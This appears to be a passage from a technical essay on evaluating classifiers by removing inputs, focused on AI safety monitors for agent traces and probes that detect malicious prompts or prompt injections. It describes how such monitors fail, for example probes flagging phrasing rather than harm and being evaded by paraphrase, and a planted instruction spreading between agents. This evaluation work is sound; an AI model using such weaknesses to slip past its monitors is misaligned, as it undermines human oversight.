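| Monitor | Violating traces caught | Safe traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
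| Haiku, no context | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Haiku, three steps of context | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| SafetyDrift | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

Removing the context raises Haiku's accuracy from 40 to 41 correct traces out of 72. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that context makes the judge more likely to raise an alarm overall but no better at telling safe traces from unsafe ones. The figures fit that conclusion, and a lower threshold would produce the same pattern. But the evidence is only two more unsafe traces caught and three more false alarms with context than without it. Even if context changed no other verdicts, the p-values for these differences would be 0.50 and 0.25.

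SafetyDrift's large lead over Haiku is unlikely to be luck, but the comparison favours SafetyDrift. Its monitor determines the agent's state the same way the labelling procedure does, using fixed rules for 85% of steps and a language model for the rest. The monitor therefore has the information used to produce the label, while Haiku has to infer what counts as a violation under the rules.

Medical researchers call a related problem incorporation bias. It arises when a test contributes to the standard used to assess it (Xiao, 2026, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*). *AgentTrust* (2026) uses the term "self-refereeing" for safety papers whose authors develop both the benchmark and the system it tests, so the benchmark favours the system's strengths.

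The labels can also count a correct judgement as an error. They record that an agent sent an e-mail after accessing sensitive data, but not whether the e-mail contained any of it. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some "violations" may be properly cleaned messages. A judge that read and approved such a message would be marked wrong.

SafetyDrift also takes the task type as an input, which nearly determines the label. All 100 research and communication traces end in a violation, as do 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the 157 others do. A rule that flagged every research and communication trace and every data-handling trace, whatever the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and flag 20 of the 171 safe traces. The test set keeps these proportions, so the rule should catch 36 of its 38 violations and flag 4 of its 34 safe traces, which is exactly SafetyDrift's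 result.

The match is probably not a coincidence. According to the paper, the chance of a violation within five steps is at least 56% from any level in data-handling tasks, and below 5% from any level in system administration and debugging. At a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, which gives the best trade-off in the paper, the monitor would flag every data-handling trace and none from the other two types. Knowing the current level may still help the monitor time its interventions, but these detection figures don't show that it helps identify dangerous traces.

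*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) proposes looking for such rules by testing whether a very simple one can predict a benchmark's labels. In its audit of released agent-safety data, command length alone predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.910. A lookup of exact tool names had an F1 of 0.901, which fell to 0.495 on domains held out of training.

### Keeping the labels fixed

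An evaluator who has the labelling rule should list every quantity it uses before removing any input. If the input to be removed is on the list, the evaluator should save the original labels and score both versions against them. If the new version needs new labels, its accuracy can't be compared with the old version's. The evaluator should then compare the two on an outcome that doesn't change, such as how many of the original violations each catches at the same false-alarm rate.

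Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, give a test for when the labelling rule isn't available. They fit models that add up a separate curve for each input, and look for a small set of inputs that reproduces the labels almost perfectly. They then fit a model with all the inputs and check whether the curves for the other inputs become flat. In the liver data, bilirubin alone explained 100% of the variation in the grade, while a model of four other measurements explained 26%.

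The test can miss part of a definition. Hagmann and colleagues applied it to sepsis, which doctors define as an infection together with an organ-failure score of at least 2. The test identified infection but missed the organ-failure score, because the score almost never changed the label. Only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a score below 2.

An input can also share a source with the label without being part of the label's definition. *AnnotateMissense* (2026), which predicts whether small genetic changes cause disease, uses scores from earlier prediction tools as inputs. Some of those tools were trained on clinical databases that overlap with the source of the labels. Its "circularity-controlled" ablation removes these scores as a group, along with data on how common each variant is, and performance falls substantially. The drop is a reason to doubt the original score,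 but the ablation can't show how much of it comes from losing leaked answers and how much from losing real biological information.

The cleanest solution is to use labels that don't depend on the classifier's inputs. Xiao tested a detector that looks for planted instructions spreading between agents. It measures how closely the text of a reply resembles the records the reply draws on. The planted instruction told an agent to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. Xiao counted the instruction as having spread only if the next two agents each did the sum with a new ticket number. An evaluator could therefore remove any of the detector's measures of text overlap without changing the labels.

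Xiao also proves that a detector with a perfect AUC against a label based on text can have any AUC from 0 to 1 against a label based on behaviour. For SafetyDrift, a behaviour-based label would come from reading the outgoing messages and recording which ones contained sensitive data.

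## How a noisy or redundant input lowers accuracy

If removing an input raises accuracy by more than chance would explain, and the labels stayed fixed, the input was making the classifier worse. There may have been too few training cases to show how little the input helps prediction, or the learner may combine inputs in a way that is wrong for these data. More training data fixes only the first problem.

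### What one extra weight costs

The correct weight for a useless input is zero. A classifier trained on a limited number of sessions will give it a weight slightly above or below zero, which adds a small random amount to every score. *A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) analyses a model simple enough to show how large this effect is.

Suppose half of all sessions are attacked. Within each class, the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Each input has its own value m. Its mean is m in attacked sessions and −m in benign ones, so m is zero for a useless input. The best classifier multiplies every input by its m, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero.

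The developer doesn't know m and has to estimate it from n training sessions, by flipping the sign of the input in the benign sessions and taking the average. The estimate has the right mean but a variance of 1/n. In a new attacked session, the input contributes its estimated weight times its value. That product has a mean of m² and a variance of

m² + m²/n + 1/n.

The m² comes from variation in the session, m²/n from the error in the weight, and 1/n from the two together. Only the 1/n remains when the input is useless. With d inputs, and S for the sum of their squared means, the total score has a mean of S and a variance of (1 + 1/n)S + d/n. The classifier misses the attack when the total falls below zero, so if we treat the total as normal,

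error = Q( S / √((1 + 1/n)S + d/n) ),

where Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. Benign sessions have the same error rate by symmetry. The term d/n is the estimation cost, and it grows with every input, good or bad. A developer who knew the true means would have an error of Q(√S).

The table gives the error for one good input with m = 1, alone and with useless inputs added. If the means were known, the error would be 15.9%.

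| Training sessions | Good input alone | With 1 useless input | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.0% | 17.6% | 24.5% | 34.3% |
| 100 | 16.1% | 16.2% | 18.3% | 24.1% |
| 500 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

With 500 sessions, one useless input costs about 0.02 percentage points. It would take about 140 of them to cost three points.

The normal approximation is rough when there are only one or two inputs. With a single input, only the sign of its weight matters, so the true error at 20 sessions is 15.9%. Adding one useless input raises it to about 16.5%. That increase is a little larger than the formula implies, but at 500 sessions the increase is still about 0.02 points.

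When attacks are rare, the effective sample size is smaller than n. If the developer estimates a separate average for each class, 20 attacked and 180 benign sessions determine the weights only as precisely as 72 evenly divided sessions would. The equivalent number is 4 × attacked × benign / (attacked + benign), which is always less than four times the number of attacks. A team with 20 attacks and a million benign sessions therefore has the equivalent of about 80 evenly divided sessions.

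Even so, a single noisy input rarely explains an accuracy gain of several points in a model with one weight per input and hundreds of training cases. If dropping the argument hash from a logistic regression trained on 500 reasonably balanced sessions raises accuracy by four points, the cause is almost certainly something other than error in estimating its weight.

### When a weak input pays for itself

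Adding a weak input raises S by m² and d by 1. For a small m², the error falls when

m² > (1/n) × S / ((1 + 1/n)S + 2d/n).

If there are few inputs relative to sessions, the fraction on the right is close to 1, and the rule is that the input's squared mean, m², must exceed the variance of its estimated weight, 1/n.

Even a weak input can raise accuracy. With 500 sessions, m only has to exceed 0.045, which means the input is right 51.8% of the time when used alone. With 20 sessions, it has to be right about 59% of the time. The threshold is lower when the classifier already has many useless inputs, because the score is so noisy that one more source of noise matters less. With 20 sessions, one good input and 20 useless ones, the break-even value of m² is about 0.016 instead of 0.05.

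The same rule covers measurement noise, provided that it is the same in training and in use. Suppose a content score has m = 1, and the method of computing it adds independent noise with variance v. Dividing by the new standard deviation turns the squared mean into 1/(1 + v). With v = 1, the error of the score used alone rises from 15.9% to 24.0%, even if the developer knows the exact means. Removing the score does not win back those eight points, since it also throws away the information that survived the noise. With 500 sessions, v would have to reach about 499 before the score stopped paying for itself. (Noise that appears only after training does more damage, because the weight was set for cleaner values.)

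All this assumes that the learner gives noisier inputs less weight, and some learners don't. The nearest-mean classifier picks the class whose average is closer. If inputs A and B both have class means of ±1, it weights them equally, even if A has a variance of 1 within each class and B a variance of 16. Its error is then 31.4%, compared with 15.9% using A alone, and more training data would not help. Dividing each input by its overall standard deviation first lowers the error to 15.6%, so B then helps slightly. An evaluator who removed B instead of rescaling it would see accuracy rise by over 15 points and might wrongly conclude that B contained no useful information.

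### The peaking phenomenon

Trunk's own example has no useless inputs at all. The i-th input has a mean of 1/√i, so each is weaker than the one before but still informative. The sum of squared means, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit, so a developer who knows the means can push the error as close to zero as desired. With estimated means the error eventually approaches 50%, because d/n grows much faster than that sum. Putting 20 training sessions into the formula gives these errors:

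| Inputs | Means known | Means estimated from 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 17.0% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| 40 | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 33.2% |

Error is lowest with about 40 inputs, twice the number of sessions. Going from 40 to 100 raises it by less than a point.

Trunk gave a clear illustration of a known effect. In *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*, Hughes (1968) had studied a classifier that sorts cases into cells, counts how often each class occurs in each cell, and assigns each case the more frequent class in its cell. Hughes calculated the accuracy averaged over all possible sets of cell probabilities and found that, for a fixed number of training cases, it rises and then falls as the cells become finer.

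A useless input harms a lookup table far more than a weighted sum, because each new input multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer training sessions in each. Take a cell where 30% of sessions are attacks, so the best possible error is 30%. If the developer labels the cell by the majority of nine training sessions, the expected error is 34%. Adding a useless input with three equally common values would leave about three sessions in each new cell and raise the expected error to 39%. With one session per cell, it would be 42%. In *Bayesian Classification and Feature Selection from Finite Data Sets* (2013), a bin-counting classifier trained on 1,024 cases from each class moved towards chance performance as the number of pure-noise inputs grew.

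This would matter for SafetyDrift if its Markov model tracked all 60 combinations of its three dimensions. Each combination would then have about 40 training transitions on average. Removing data exposure would leave 12 combinations, with an average of about 200 transitions each.

Duin (1978), in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*, attributes peaking to both bad features and bad estimators. Duin showed that the error averaged over a whole family of problems does not peak as long as the learner uses the right estimators. The usual plug-in method treats the estimated means as the true ones. A learner given the distribution of means across the family could discount the estimates that were probably noise. Duin also traced Hughes's result partly to special properties of the lookup-table setting.

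According to the pattern-recognition website 37steps, peaking disappears from Trunk's example if the developer knows the order of the inputs and gives the later ones much smaller weights. It also disappears if the inputs arrive in random order, since good ones keep turning up among the weak. Ranking them by their measured performance leaves some fluctuation but no systematic peak. 37steps concludes that peaking may be much weaker in practice, though no classifier can fully prevent it, because a weak input can always look good by chance in one dataset. I think the table above should be read the same way. It shows that extra inputs can lower accuracy, but real inputs are rarely arranged neatly from best to worst.

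### When there are about as many inputs as cases

Peaking suggests a U-shaped error curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, note that researchers have also observed more complicated shapes, including a second fall in error, now called double descent. Several theoretical studies suggest that the ratio of inputs to training cases is what matters.

The standard example is a linear classifier fitted by least squares. With 25 training examples per class, 37steps found a sharp peak in its error at exactly 50 inputs, one for each training example. Loog and Viering (2022) explain in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* that this classifier must correct for correlations between inputs by dividing by the amount of variation in each direction of the data. When there are about as many inputs as training examples, some directions show almost no variation, and small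 errors in estimating that variation have enormous effects.

For independent normal inputs, the extra squared error from estimating the weights is the noise variance times d/(n − d − 1), where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of cases, and d is below n − 1. With 50 cases, cutting 10 inputs to 9 lowers this factor from 0.26 to 0.23, while cutting 45 to 44 lowers it from 11.3 to 8.8. When there are almost as many inputs as cases, removing almost any weak input therefore produces a large gain, which depends more on the number of inputs than on which one is removed.

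The effect reverses when there are more inputs than cases. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. For n cases and d inputs, the factor becomes n/(d − n − 1). With 50 cases, it is 1.0 for 100 inputs and 5.6 for 60. Removing 40 useless inputs would therefore increase the noise in the predictions, although the remaining inputs would also capture more of the signal. A penalty on large weights, tuned on validation data, greatly reduces the peak in noise that occurs when the numbers of inputs and cases are close, which is another reason to retune both versions in an ablation.

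Some learners are more prone to this problem than others. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained a range of learners on increasing amounts of data from 265 datasets and looked for error curves that rose or bulged instead of falling smoothly. About 14% of the curves showed a statistically significant rise or bulge. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 3.8% for nearest neighbours and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 24.9% for naive Bayes with normal distributions, 27.9% for a basic neural network and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of the least-squares classifier. The study varied the number of cases, not inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of removing inputs.

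### Counting the same evidence twice

A redundant input lowers the accuracy of a logistic regression no more than a useless input does. It can lower the accuracy of naive Bayes much more, and extra data does not help.

Naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent within each class and multiplies their probabilities. In an example from Kuncheva and colleagues, two diseases are equally common, and an animal has two of three possible signs. The classifier calculates 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.072 for one disease and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.014 for the other, and picks the disease with the larger product. If the signs are independent within each disease, this is the best possible rule.

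Now suppose that attacked and benign sessions are equally common. An outbound call occurs in 80% of attacked sessions and 20% of benign ones, and a long response in 75% and 25%. For a session with an outbound call and a short response, the call gives a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4, meaning that it is four times as probable in an attacked session. The short response gives 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together they give

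4 × 1/3 = 4/3,

which favours "attacked", with a probability of 57%. If the developer measures length in both words and characters, and the two measures always agree, naive Bayes counts the short response twice:

4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9.

The probability of an attack drops to 31%, and the verdict changes to "benign", although the developer has learned nothing new about the session.

When the two inputs point to different labels, the original classifier always follows the outbound call, so its accuracy over all sessions is 80%. The version with the copy always follows the response length, and its accuracy is 75%. Removing the redundant copy therefore raises accuracy by five points. More training data would not change this, because with the copy included, naive Bayes combines the ratios wrongly even when it estimates each one correctly.

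Dependence between inputs doesn't always lower accuracy. Kuncheva and colleagues note reports that naive Bayes tolerates various degrees of it. One reason is that accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls on. If the developer had copied both inputs, the ratio would have been (4/3)² = 16/9, which still favours "attacked". But the scores would become more extreme, so a threshold set for the old version could produce a different number of alarms.

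Logistic regression avoids the problem because it fits all the weights together. In the example, the correct weight for response length is ln 3 = 1.10, so two copies can each have a weight of 0.55. An L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of squared weights, favours this even split because 0.55² + 0.55² is half of 1.10². With this penalty, the two copies get a slightly larger total weight than a single input would. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of absolute weights, is the same for any split, so which copy gets the weight may be arbitrary.

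### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a session the label of the most similar training sessions. It usually learns no weights, so it cannot reduce the influence of a useless input.

The good input in Trunk's model has means of ±1 and a variance of 1. The squared distance between two sessions averages 2 if they belong to the same class and 6 if they don't, a gap of 4. Each useless input adds 2 to both averages, which leaves the gap unchanged, but it also adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2.8. With twenty useless inputs, that standard deviation rises to 12.6, which makes the gap hard to detect. More training sessions help by supplying closer neighbours, but the number needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

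Including an input twice doubles its contribution to the squared distance. Recording response length in characters instead of thousands of characters multiplies its contribution by a million, so the classifier's output then depends almost entirely on length. Removing response length could then produce a very large gain in accuracy, but rescaling it would have produced that gain too.

### L1 and L2 penalties

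Regularisation reduces the accuracy lost to estimating weights, but how much depends on the penalty. Shrinking every weight by the same factor would not change any classification in Trunk's model, because halving all the weights halves the total score and leaves its sign unchanged. To improve accuracy, the penalty has to shrink the weights on useless inputs more than those on useful ones.

With 20 training sessions, for example, a useless input's weight has a standard deviation of 0.22, while the good input's weight is around 1. If the developer deletes every weight smaller than 0.45, fewer than one of 20 useless inputs remains on average, and the error falls from about 24% to roughly 19%. An L1 penalty has a similar effect because it tends to set small weights to exactly zero.

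*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that when a few inputs are enough for good predictions, the number of training cases that L1-regularised logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. With an L2 penalty, on some problems it grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs. Going from 10 irrelevant inputs to 1,000 multiplies their number by 100 but its logarithm by only 3.

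The proof for L2 uses rotation. Suppose a developer replaces response length and content score with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. An L2 learner makes the same predictions from these mixtures as from the originals, because the rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. It therefore can't use the fact that only one of the original inputs matters. Rotation does change the L1 penalty. Weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, but the equivalent weights on the mixtures are both 0.71 in size and give a penalty of 1.41, so L1 favours solutions that use few of the original inputs. Ng shows that unregularised logistic regression and ordinary neural networks are also unaffected by rotation, while naive Bayes and standard decision trees are affected.

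Ng's simulations used 100 training cases and up to 1,000 inputs. When only one input was relevant, the error stayed very low with L1 but rapidly approached 50% with L2 as irrelevant inputs were added. L1 also did clearly better when three inputs were relevant, and when each input was half as relevant as the one before. These conditions suit L1 because a few inputs carry most of the signal. A linear probe's signal may be spread over many of its 3,584 activations, so L1 may have less of an advantage there.

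### Trees and neural networks

At each branch, a decision tree splits the data on whichever input best separates the classes. It uses a useless input only if that input happens to look best, which is unlikely near the top of the tree, where there are many cases, and more likely in small branches. An argument hash is riskier than a useless yes/no input because it offers more places to split, up to 19 in a branch with 20 sessions, and any of them could separate the classes by chance.

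Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, compared trees and neural networks on 45 datasets, with about 10,000 cases in the medium-sized benchmark. They ranked the inputs by importance with a random forest and removed the least important ones. Removing up to half of the inputs hardly affected the accuracy of boosted trees. Trees trained only on the removed inputs were very inaccurate when these were the bottom 20%, and still quite inaccurate when they were the bottom 50%, so most of the removed inputs were uninformative, not just redundant.

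Removing the inputs narrowed the gap between trees and a basic neural network, and adding inputs of random noise widened it. The removal experiment alone would be weaker evidence, because the forest used to select which inputs to drop may have kept the ones that suit trees. Adding noise avoids that problem. Grinsztajn and colleagues also rotated the data at random, which mixed the inputs together. The neural networks then did better than the trees, as we would expect from Ng's argument, since rotation removes the trees' advantage but doesn't affect the basic network.

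Noisy inputs therefore usually do no harm to boosted trees. Yu and colleagues' 42-input fraud detector blocked more attacks without six context inputs. Because it used boosted trees and had 7,200 training sessions, the difficulty of learning from those inputs is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, works differently from all of these. Its developers train a neural network on a huge number of artificial datasets. To classify a new session, the network takes in the labelled training sessions and the new one, and outputs a prediction without fitting new weights. This is in effect close to Duin's remedy for peaking, because the network was trained on many problems with useless inputs and can discount an input that resembles those.

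*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested TabPFN on synthetic data with added irrelevant or correlated inputs, different sample sizes and wrong labels. Its performance stayed high and stable, and the network's attention, which controls how strongly it draws on each part of the data, stayed concentrated on the informative inputs. The paper suggests that pretraining on artificial data with causal structure may explain this. But the synthetic test data probably resembles the pretraining data more than attack logs do, so a real risk classifier could be less robust.

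*TabPFN* (2025), a statistical assessment, raises the same concern about a mismatch between the pretraining data and the problem at hand. It also reports that the model's error seemed to stop improving beyond about 10,000 cases, and that the version available then could not handle more than 500 inputs. That input limit is high enough for a four-input monitor but too low for a probe that uses 3,584 activations.

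## How a misleading input lowers accuracy, and when removing it hurts

A useless input lowers accuracy when the learner has too few cases to set its weight, or when the learner combines inputs wrongly. A misleading input can lower accuracy even if the learner has unlimited data and makes no mistakes, because the input relates to the label differently in the training data than in use. A rule that fits the training data perfectly then gives wrong answers in use. More data from the same source doesn't help, because it fits the same rule.

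A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. A spurious correlation is a link between an input and the label that depends on how the data was collected, or on some other circumstance that may change. When that circumstance changes, the input becomes misleading.

### A cue that reverses

Suppose half of all sessions are attacked and a monitor has two yes/no cues, which are independent given the label. The first cue is right 80% of the time in both training and use. The second is right 90% of the time in training but only 30% of the time in use.

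When the cues disagree in the training data, the second is right 69% of the time (odds of 9 to 4). The best classifier for these data therefore follows the second cue in every disagreement, so it is as accurate as that cue alone.

| Version | Accuracy on training-like data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 90% | 30% |
| First cue only | 80% | 80% |

Removing the second cue lowers accuracy by 10 points on data like the training data and raises it by 50 points in use. An evaluator whose test set comes from the same source as the training data will see only the drop, and a larger test set from that source would make the drop look more certain.

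In practice, the relation may reverse in only some sessions. If a share q of sessions still behaves as in training, the version with both cues has an accuracy of 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q). This equals 80%, the accuracy without the cue, when q is 5/6, so removing the cue raises accuracy when more than one session in six shows the reversed relation.

Retraining the classifier on labelled sessions from actual use would do no better here than removing the misleading cue. That cue is right 30% of the time, so predicting the opposite of what it indicates would be right 70% of the time. The first cue alone is right 80% of the time, so the best accuracy remains 80%.

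### Noise that appears after training

An input can also mislead without reversing, if it becomes noisier after training. Suppose two scores have class means of ±1 and a variance of 1 within each class. A well-trained classifier weights them equally and has an error of 7.9%. Then the second score picks up extra noise with variance v, perhaps because a new tool truncates the text it is computed from. The error becomes

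Q(2 / √(2 + v)),

where Q is again the upper tail of the normal distribution. With v = 15, the errors are the same as in the earlier nearest-mean example, 31.4% with both scores and 15.9% without the second. Retraining on the noisier data would cut the second score's weight to a sixteenth of the other's and lower the error to 15.1%.

Removing the input starts to help when v exceeds 2, far below the threshold of 499 in the earlier content-score example, where the noise was already present in training.

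Typos in prompts are a common source of such noise. *Latent Undertow* (2026) uses only clean text to train its probes for malicious prompts, so the probes first encounter perturbations when they are in use. Their cross-validated AUC on clean text is 0.998, but this does not measure how well they handle typos.

### Academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found a likely spurious correlation in a classifier for prompts about biological weapons. They trained logistic regressions on the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. Researchers can interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which is much harder with raw activations. The training prompts were synthetic,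 and the team asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

The classifier used one feature as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. The feature activated on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headers. It was active in 10–15% of prompts in three of the synthetic datasets, and a large majority of that activity was in harmless prompts. Asking for italics doesn't make a question about pathogens safe, so the link was probably an accident of how the prompts were generated.

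The team set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on all but two of the synthetic test sets, and the effect on human-written prompts was neutral.

These falls in accuracy resemble the 10-point loss in the two-cue example, because the test sets contained the same correlation as the training data. One test set consisted of another set's prompts converted into other languages and encodings, such as Korean and base64. Despite this large distribution shift, academic formatting was still correlated with harmless prompts, so removing the feature still lowered accuracy. A misleading input can therefore raise accuracy even on a test set that looks very different from the training data. Such a test set can reveal that the input is misleading only if the input's relation to the label has changed.

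The result on human-written prompts is harder to interpret. It suggests that the feature was of little use there, but removing it did not raise accuracy, so there is no sign that the feature was lowering it.

### Probes that recognise phrasing

Another way to find a misleading input is to edit the test cases without changing the classifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues did this in *False Sense of Security* (2025) with probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the activations at the end of each prompt in seven open language models.

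The probes' accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets but fell by 4 to 99 percentage points on new datasets. In the worst case, a probe recognised none of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the classification threshold, and not AUC, so some of the drop may come from the threshold.

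Their more informative experiment changed one aspect of the prompts at a time. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct answer for these cleaned prompts is "benign". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The table gives the accuracy on prompts from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

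| Language model | Original (malicious) | Cleaned (benign) | Cleaned and paraphrased (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged roughly three-quarters of the cleaned prompts, which no longer contained anything harmful, but stopped flagging most of them once the phrasing changed. Individual words also influenced the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

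This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but weaker evidence that they detected nothing else, because the paraphrases may also have drifted towards the style of the benign training prompts. The training data also contained few harmless prompts written like attacks, so training did little to discourage the probes from relying on phrasing. Results on a different task are more favourable to probes. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for were fully right on 60% of 220 deliberately deceptive queries, compared with 36–39% for three text-based classifiers.

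### Why deleting the shortcut may not work

Removing the dataset-specific features that a probe relies on may barely change its performance. Fomin tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, where a probe's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 on datasets held out of training. To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features and looked at the 50 with the largest weights. Fourteen of them lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was left out. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features supplied the same information.

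Fomin also removed information about the source dataset more thoroughly, by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified it. Performance on the left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some individual datasets changed much more. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks sent by e-mail, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in tool responses. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so deleting the dataset directions also removes some of the information that identifies attacks.

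Probes for injected instructions in an agent's tool responses have a similar weakness. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that the usual evaluation takes its harmless cases from other moments of attacked runs, so attacks and harmless cases also differ in text length and position in the conversation. A logistic regression on seven numbers for position and length, with no access to the words or the activations, had an AUC of 0.91–0.98. Its AUC dropped to 0.65–0.75 when the harmless cases were "clean twins", the same moments of the same tasks without the injection.

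A developer can't delete position and length from a probe's input, because that information is spread through the activations. Kale and Vishwanath instead changed the training data, adding clean twins and harmless text formatted like an attack. With the same type of classifier, the median share of clean twins flagged fell from 59% to 17% in applications seen during training, and the share of successful attacks flagged rose from 91% to 95%. But in new applications, at the default threshold, the probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, down from 89%.

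In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to the prompt, asking the model to classify the message, and took the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction, though they don't claim that the probe now detects harmfulness itself.

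### Asthma and pneumonia

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example of a misleading input, in models that predict which pneumonia patients will die so that hospitals can treat low-risk patients at home. The models had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had died less often than others. They had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them.

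A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die if they get intensive care and 20% if they go home. A model trained on hospital records predicts a 5% risk for a patient with asthma, which is correct as long as the hospital keeps sending these patients to intensive care. If the hospital starts sending them home because of the low score, their risk rises to 20%. No test on past records can reveal the error, and removing asthma would make the model less accurate on those records.

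Removing asthma and retraining would only partly solve the problem. The new model would treat patients with asthma like everyone else and predict a risk of about 10%, which is still half the true risk for those sent home. The prediction might be even lower, because the model could learn some of asthma's effect from correlated inputs such as wheezing.

Caruana and colleagues preferred to correct asthma's effect on the score. Their model adds up a separate term for each input, so a doctor can see that the asthma term lowers the score. The doctor can then set that term to zero or raise it without changing the others. Including asthma during training also helps keep its effect in that term, where a doctor can find it.

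The labels for an agent monitor can be misleading in the same way. If an older filter blocks most attacks that use a certain tool before they do damage, and the labels record only damage, the tool will look safe. It will stop being safe if the company replaces the filter with the new monitor.

### Khani and Liang's theorem

Removing a spurious input can lower accuracy even when the other inputs fully determine the label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove this for linear regression without noise. Their models have more inputs than training cases and use the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data perfectly.

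In the paper's simplest example, the label is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious input is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. There is one training case, with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

Without s, the smallest weights that fit this case give the prediction 2z₁. With s, the learner can split the weight, putting 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. The prediction is then

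z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The training case contains no information about z₂, whose correct weight is 2. The model without s gives z₂ a weight of 0, and the model with s in effect gives it a weight of α. Removing s therefore increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. If α = 2, the model with s has no error. If α = −2, removing s halves the error.

The general result has the same form. For a new case, let u be the error of the model without s, which comes entirely from aspects of the data that the training cases never showed. Let v be the part of s that comes from those same aspects, and w the weight that the full model gives to s. The full model's error is then u − wv, so it has the lower mean squared error exactly when

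w² × mean(v²) < 2w × mean(uv).

This holds only if s is related to the label in the same direction in the unseen aspects as in training, and w is not too large. Because some groups of cases vary mostly in one unseen aspect and some in another, removing s can raise accuracy for one group and lower it for another. Khani and Liang also prove that the relation between s and the label isn't enough to predict whether removing s will raise or lower accuracy. Even if the two are independent in both the training and the test data, the model with s can be more accurate.

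Removing one spurious input can also increase reliance on another. In a second example, the learner divides a total weight of 2 equally between a genuine input and two spurious ones, giving each 2/3. Removing one spurious input raises the weight on the other to 1.

### Who gains and who loses

Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks, which their theorem doesn't cover. They trained one network on 1,000 labelled photos to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, and gave it an extra input recording whether the person wore earrings.

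| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

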